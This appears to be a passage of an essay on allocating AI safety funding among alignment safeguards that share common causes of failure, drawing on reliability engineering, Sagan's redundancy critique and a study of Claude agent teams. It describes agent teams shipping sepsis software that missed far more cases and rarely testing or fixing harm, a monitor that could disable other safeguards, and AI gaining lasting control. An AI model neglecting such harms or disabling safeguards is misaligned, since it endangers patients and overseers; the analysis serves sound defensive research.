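| Cut γ by a fraction f | fγ(1 − P) |
| Add an outside barrier that fails with probability q | (1 − q)(γ + (1 − γ)P) |

Cutting γ removes slightly less than fγ, because the barriers can still fail separately when the shared cause no longer arises. An outside barrier is the only option in the table that reduces both terms, because it multiplies the whole risk by q.

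### Which purchase is best

In this example, three barriers each fail 10% of the time when the shared cause is absent, so P is 0.1%. The table shows the probability of joint failure after each purchase, for three values of γ.

| | γ = 2% | γ = 0.1% | γ = 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No purchase | 2.10% | 0.200% | 0.110% |
| Halve one barrier's own failures | 2.05% | 0.150% | 0.060% |
| Add a fourth exposed barrier that fails 10% of the time | 2.01% | 0.110% | 0.020% |
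| Halve γ | 1.10% | 0.150% | 0.105% |
| Add an outside barrier that fails half the time | 1.05% | 0.100% | 0.055% |

When γ is 2%, ordinary improvements barely reduce the risk. Even an exposed barrier that failed only under the shared cause would leave a risk of 2.00%. An outside barrier that worked just 5% of the time would leave slightly less, 1.99%, although anyone who tested it alone would probably reject it.

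When γ is 0.01%, adding the fourth exposed barrier is clearly the best use of resources. Halving one barrier's failures removes ten times as much risk as halving γ, and nearly as much as adding the outside barrier.

Halving γ and halving one barrier's failures are equally good when γ = P, which is 0.1% here. The better choice between the fourth exposed barrier and the outside barrier changes at a slightly lower γ, about 0.08%.

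As the barriers improve, halving γ becomes the better choice at lower values of γ. Three techniques that each fail 30% of the time have a P of 2.7%. If γ is 2%, halving one technique's failures removes 1.3 percentage points of risk and halving γ removes 1.0, so improving the technique is the better choice. If each technique fails 10% of the time, with γ still at 2%, halving γ removes 20 times as much risk as halving one technique's failures.

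Engineers give similar advice about hardware. In the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Harry Jones (2025) writes that common-cause failures are typically a tenth of all failures. He recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, physical separation, and avoiding shared power, control or location.

### Prices and diminishing returns

The purchases won't all cost the same. If γ is 2%, the funder should halve γ rather than one barrier's failures, unless halving γ costs more than 20 times as much. If γ is 0.01%, the funder should halve the barrier's failures instead, unless that costs more than ten times as much as halving γ.

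Diminishing returns usually make it worth doing some of both. Suppose x units of money divide γ by 1 + x, and y units divide P by 1 + y. The last bit of money then does equally well in both places when, to a close approximation,

(1 + x) / (1 + y) = √(γ/P),

where γ and P are the values before any spending. With 6 units and γ at 2%, the funder should spend about 5.5 units on the shared cause and 0.5 on the barriers, which leaves a risk of 0.37%. Spending everything on the shared cause is almost as good, at 0.39%, but spending everything on the barriers leaves 2.01%. With γ at 0.01%, the best division is about 0.9 units on the shared cause and 5.1 on the barriers.

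### When nobody knows γ

The probability of joint failure increases linearly with γ, so a funder who is unsure of γ can use its average. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 10% chance that γ is 2% and a 90% chance that it is 0.01%. The average is about 0.21%, twice P, so halving γ is better than halving one barrier's failures, even though γ is probably only 0.01%. Halving γ would still be better if the chance that γ is 2% were anything above about 4.5%.

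A funder can't easily halve the probability of a cause that nobody has identified. An outside barrier may still work against such a cause, but someone has to judge whether the barrier really is outside.

Measurement can help with that judgement. Suppose researchers propose two new techniques that each fail 10% of the time when the shared cause is absent. Only one is exposed to that cause, but nobody knows which one. The funder already has the three exposed barriers from before.

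| Plan | Joint failure if γ = 2% | Joint failure if γ = 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build one new technique at random | 1.11% | 0.0155% |
| Build one at random and add another ordinary exposed barrier | 1.10% | 0.0065% |
| Find out which one is outside, then build it | 0.21% | 0.0110% |
| Build both | 0.20% | 0.0020% |

When γ is 2%, the study is worth far more than another ordinary barrier and almost as much as building both techniques, but when γ is 0.01%, the extra barrier is worth more. Measuring joint failures is therefore most useful when the shared cause may be common and the result could change what the funder builds.

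A small test can detect a large γ. If all three existing barriers are tested on the same 200 cases, they should fail together about four times when γ is 2%, and most likely never when it is 0.01%. Telling 0.1% from 0.01% would take thousands of cases. The shared cause must also appear in the test cases about as often as it does in real use, which nobody can arrange for systems that don't exist yet.

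### Research on where to put spares

Reliability engineers call their version of this choice the redundancy allocation problem. The designer decides how many spares to buy, of which types, and where to put them. *Optimization of system reliability in the presence of common cause failures* (2007) was the first work on the problem to allow both common causes of failure and a mix of component types. In its solutions, accounting for common causes led to different and better designs.

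The example with γ at 2% shows why mixing can matter so much. If the developer rebuilds one of the three barriers on a different principle, so that the shared cause no longer affects it but it still fails 10% of the time, joint failure drops from 2.10% to 0.30%. The change would still lower joint failure slightly if the rebuilt barrier failed 70% of the time.

In cost models, a shared cause of failure barely changes how many identical components to buy. In *Component redundancy allocation in optimal cost preventive maintenance scheduling*, Siopa, Garção and Silva (2013) look for the number of components and the maintenance schedule that minimize the combined cost of purchases, repairs and failures. They recommend no redundancy where failures are cheap, and note that extra components leave the common-cause term unchanged.

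Suppose that a system failure costs 10,000 times as much as one component, and that each component fails 10% of the time. If failures are independent, a fourth component saves 9 times its price and a fifth only 0.9 times, so the designer should stop at four. With a γ of 2%, the savings are 8.8 and 0.88 times the price, so four is still the right number. But the remaining expected loss is 201 times the price of a component, compared with 1 under independence, so the designer should be willing to pay up to 200 times that price to remove the shared cause. An extra barrier exposed to the shared cause therefore removes almost as much risk as it would under independence, but it is a poor use of a limited budget if the designer can address the shared cause instead.

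Where spares are placed also matters. Suppose a monitor and a reviewer must both work, and each fails independently 10% of the time. With two separate chains, each with its own monitor and reviewer, both chains fail 3.6% of the time. If either monitor can alert either reviewer, the system fails 2.0% of the time. Modok, Chowdhury and Kundu (2026), in *Active Redundancy Allocation Strategy at Component and System Level*, derive conditions for the best placement of two different spares when the components may depend on each other.

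Designers can consider several objectives without combining them into one. Gholinezhad and Zeinal-Hamadani (2026), in *A New Model for Multi-Objective Redundancy Allocation Problem with Non-Identical Components*, produce a range of designs that trade reliability against cost, with different components in the same subsystem and spares that either run continuously or wait on standby. The mathematics would suit alignment too, but funders can't look up a price and failure rate for debate or Scientist AI the way an engineer can for a pump.

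### Several versions or one good version

In 1997, Les Hatton asked whether a developer should spend a fixed amount of effort on several ordinary versions of a program or on one excellent version. He favoured several versions with a majority vote. Although their failures are linked, he expected them to be more reliable together than the best single program the same effort could produce, and he expected this advantage to grow as reliability targets get stricter.

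Littlewood, Popov and Strigini disputed this in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000). They compared how often a single program failed with how often a majority of three did, using the 27 programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment. On average, voting reduced failures by a factor of 19. They then removed the worst programs one at a time to imitate a better development process. The factor fell to 7 but later rose to as much as 92, broadly as Hatton's argument requires.

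A second experiment, with 20 programs under six simulated conditions, showed the opposite trend. The factor ranged from about 2 to 64 and tended to be smaller where the programs were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer Hatton's question. They conclude that dependence can rise or fall as programs improve, so nobody can call diversity cost-effective without measuring that dependence.

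Suppose the same money could buy either three ordinary programs that vote or one program that fails a tenth as often. The three would be better for Knight and Leveson's full set of programs, where voting reduced failures by a factor of 19, but worse in four of the six conditions in the second experiment. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that the computer scientist Lui Sha, who also assumed a limited development budget, almost always favoured a single reliable version.

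Extrapolating from past experiments is also risky because the benefit of pairing programs may change as the programs improve. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) paired programs from the two universities in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A pair failed about 11 times in a million, which is 64 times less often than a single program but 30 times more often than independence would imply. If both groups later wrote programs that were 100 times better, the pairs would be 100 times better if the first ratio stayed the same, or 10,000 times better if the second did. No theory favours either assumption.

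Popov and colleagues find one robust reason to require different methods: it protects a developer who doesn't know which method is good. Suppose programs written by one method fail 1% of the time, programs written by another fail 20% of the time, and failures are independent once the methods are chosen. Two programs by the same method then fail together either 0.01% or 4% of the time, which averages to about 2% if the developer picks the method at random. Using one program of each kind gives 0.2%. The developer gives up the chance of 0.01% to avoid the risk of 4%, which seems a good trade when techniques are as uncertain as those for alignment.

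AI has made extra versions of a program much cheaper. Ron and colleagues believe their experiment confirms Hatton's view that several versions are useful despite shared faults. In their data, 68% of groups of three programs made no mistakes, compared with 56% of single programs, and the worst group failed far less often than the worst single program. But they didn't compare equal budgets, which would have required spending the cost of the other two programs on testing and correcting the first.

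### How extra barriers can do harm

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that redundancy can increase risk, whereas the extra barriers considered so far have at worst wasted money. His example was the rush to add guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Ghaffarzadegan explains Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. An additional component can introduce a common error. A second aircraft engine helps if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, any new guard could be an accomplice of the attackers. People may also do less because they expect others to act, which Sagan calls social shirking. Finally, people who feel safer may take bigger risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

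In the formula, γ can rise with the number of barriers. When γ is 2% and each barrier fails 10% of the time, a fourth exposed barrier does net harm if it raises γ by more than 0.088 percentage points. An AI monitor that can change or stop other systems could do this, because a fault in the monitor, or an attacker who controls it, could disable the other safeguards. A monitor that can only raise an alarm is less dangerous.

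The size of the shirking effect depends heavily on the assumptions. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's model, in which a single guard is 75% effective and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. In Bunn's alternative, each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, and guards otherwise fail independently, the results are:

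| Guards | Attacks stopped in Sagan's model | Attacks stopped in Bunn's alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

In Sagan's model, adding a third guard does slight harm, and six guards are useless. In Bunn's model, extra guards soon stop helping but do little harm. Bunn considers his own model more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, but he stresses that no public data show how strong the effects are.

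Adding guards can also improve security. A few guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, while a larger force might stay. More guards also make it possible to require two people for every critical task, and one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five. Bunn proposed using mock attacks to measure how the size of a guard force affects its performance. A developer could similarly run mock attacks against all its AI safeguards together, with and without the latest addition.

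Other researchers have reached mixed conclusions. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, common errors made extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made the problem worse. Overcompensation did no harm by itself but left the site more vulnerable to a common error. Because the simulation builds in these mechanisms, it tests whether Sagan's argument is coherent. *Redundancy and Reliability* shows mathematically that free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable, even with an unlimited budget. But Yellman (2006) argues in *Redundancy in Designs* that an earlier article in the same journal exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy.

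### Shirking in teams of AI agents

Something like shirking also occurs among AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams in which one manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because catching 95% of cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

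With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, software written by teams detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than software written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

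In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice harm and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This fits diffusion of responsibility, although the adjustment can't prove causation. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

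More checking didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other's work, and review by the manager, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole product, with authority to change any part of it, and having the manager write a document of safety requirements. This combination brought every model back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but one model still fell 8 points short on the news task.

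The experiment doesn't directly test whether extra barriers do harm, because the programmers were dividing up one job rather than backing each other up. The two goals also conflicted, so a less safe result was cheaper, and all the models were from Anthropic. But the experiment shows that a developer can add several reviewers without gaining a working barrier, and that somebody has to be responsible for how the parts interact. A funder may do better to pay one team to test how existing safeguards work together than to pay for another safeguard.

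### Small budgets

A small budget can also favour concentration. A new technique may need years of work before it stops anything. If two techniques each need 2 units of money to work at all, a funder with 3 units should complete one of them instead of giving 1.5 to each.

However, if companies already pay for human feedback and AI feedback, a small foundation can put all its money into a single outside barrier and still make the field's barriers more diverse. The values of γ and P that matter to the foundation are those for all the barriers in place, whoever paid for them.

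### Candidates outside training

Dung and Mai recommend techniques that fail in different conditions. In this model, that means looking for outside barriers, which a shared cause of failure would not affect. Such causes include a shared pretrained model, reliance on the same human judgements, faulty training software and gaps in common tests.

Limits on what a system can reach, such as network isolation and narrow permissions, are one candidate because they rely on ordinary computer security, which a mistake in the reward model doesn't weaken. They can still fail through human error, as when the supposedly isolated tests of Claude models were connected to the internet. They might also depend on training more than they appear to if related AI models write or maintain the security software. Strict limits carry a safety tax, so developers will be tempted to relax them.

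Societal resilience, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urged in November 2026, is further removed from training. It includes repairing vulnerable software quickly, keeping manual backups for essential services, and preparing for pandemics. Hospitals that can work without their computers are protected from a cyberattack however the attacker's AI was trained. But resilience protects only against catastrophes that people can withstand or recover from, and it may come too late if an AI system has already gained lasting control. A system that plans its attack could also target the backups. If the defenders rely on the same models as the attacker, some of the shared causes of failure return.

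Resilience can still be a good investment despite these doubts. Suppose γ is 2%, resilience fails half the time, and the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that it is outside the shared cause. The expected probability of joint failure is then 1.55%, compared with 2.01% if the funder instead adds a fourth exposed barrier that fails 10% of the time. The exposed barrier is better only if the chance that resilience is outside the shared cause falls below about 4%. This comparison applies only to catastrophes that resilience could stop, and a funder should estimate separately what share of catastrophes those are.

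Slower development gives researchers time to lower P and to find shared causes before they matter, but it isn't itself a barrier. A rule that halts development when a warning sign appears could be one, but only if somebody notices the sign, has the authority to act and does so in time. If the warning comes from the same tests that developers used to train the system, gaps in those tests can also make the rule fail. Slowing one company may achieve little if its rivals continue.

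Competition is also a shared cause of failure. It could lead developers to reject Scientist AI, loosen access limits and abandon a rule that halts development. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an intense race defeats all three of these barriers, and that otherwise each fails independently half the time. If their failures are independent of those of the three training techniques, which leave a 2.10% risk, adding one of these barriers lowers the total risk to 1.47%, adding two lowers it to 1.15%, and adding all three lowers it to 1.00%. Resilience may reduce the risk more than the third of these barriers, because governments and hospitals can prepare without the consent of the companies in the race. The 1.00% figure may be too low, because a race could also push developers to cut corners in training, and then the two groups would tend to fail together.
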